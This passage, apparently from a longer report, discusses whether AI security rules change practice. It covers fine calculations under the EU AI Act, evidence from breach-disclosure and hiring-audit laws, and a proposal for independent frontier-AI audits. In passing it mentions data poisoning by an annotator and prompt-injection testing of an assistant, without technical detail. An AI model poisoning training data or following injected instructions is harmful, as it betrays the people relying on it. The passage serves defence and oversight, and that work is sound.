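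Sceptics expect companies to produce documents and carry on as before. The invented defence that cost $90,000 a year more than it saved shows when this would happen. Suppose that Article 15 did apply to the model, and treat dollars and euros as equal. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk requirements is also €15 million or 3% of turnover. A large company usually faces the higher of the two amounts, while the Omnibus gives small mid-cap companies, the size above small and medium-sized firms, the lower one. For such a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is €3 million. The defence would then be worth buying if leaving it out meant a yearly chance of that fine of more than

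€90,000 / €3,000,000 = 3%.

For a company facing a fine of €15 million, the figure is 0.6%. But if a €20,000 set of policies would satisfy an inspector just as well, the company saves money by buying the policies. The size of the fine matters less than whether the inspector can tell a working defence from written policies.

Earlier security laws had a limited effect. In the 2000s, most US states passed laws that required companies to tell people when their data had leaked, but did not prescribe any paperwork about prevention. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), compared states before and after adoption and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. These laws may be a poor precedent for dealing with attacks on machine learning, because a company cannot disclose that its model was poisoned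 if it has not noticed.

In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Kwon and Johnson found that healthcare organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures later, but the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. Organisations that invest voluntarily may also be better run in other ways, so the study does not prove that compulsion made the spending less effective.

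Compulsory AI audits have a worse record. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for bias and publish the results. Investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools, and outsiders cannot check that decision. A security law with the same loophole could produce the same result. The AI Act leaves less room for this because it lists high-risk uses. Providers can still conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, but they must document that assessment and show it to the authorities on request.

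On this evidence, a rule is more likely to change practice if it names an action that somebody outside the team can verify. For example, a rule could require a company to have someone other than the original annotator relabel a sample from each group, and to keep the results so that an inspector could ask for them. This might have caught the gift-card annotator, whereas a requirement to "maintain a data governance policy" would not have. But attacks change faster than laws, so a rule this specific belongs in a standard that experts can revise.

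### What an outside auditor needs to see

A company's statement about its own security usually describes what it intends to do and the results it chose to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders cannot judge such statements from public information, because it does not show the exact conditions of a test, whether the result holds more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because some details would help attackers and others need an expert to interpret them.

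One proposal is for independent auditors to examine confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. Depending on the audit's purpose, they would need access to the model's internals, the training process, staff, governance records and records of how the company allocates computing power. They would choose their own measures of success instead of confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

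The paper deals with developers of frontier models, but the same approach could be applied to the refund assistant and the fraud detector:

| The company's statement | What an auditor would ask for |
|---|---|
| "We test our assistant against prompt injection." | The records of every run, including failures, and a chance to try new attacks on the released version |
| "We check our training data." | The log of who labelled each record, and a sample to relabel |
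| "Unsafe models do not reach customers." | Past release decisions, and interviews with people who objected to one |

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, since a well-tested model can still be at risk if its parameters are stored on a poorly protected server. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors mostly assess a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level for all frontier developers. They recommend the second level, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the methods to do this.

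Little direct evidence supports the proposal, because audits this deep hardly exist. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits. The contributors acknowledge that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and that a company which chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. They therefore recommend accrediting auditors, making them disclose financial ties, and creating a body to audit them.

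An audit can also become outdated within days or weeks if the model, the software around it or its users' behaviour changes. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold. If a company retrains its fraud detector every quarter, a finding about the labels would lapse when the next file of payments arrived. The auditor would then have to return four times a year or check that the company's own relabelling works without supervision.
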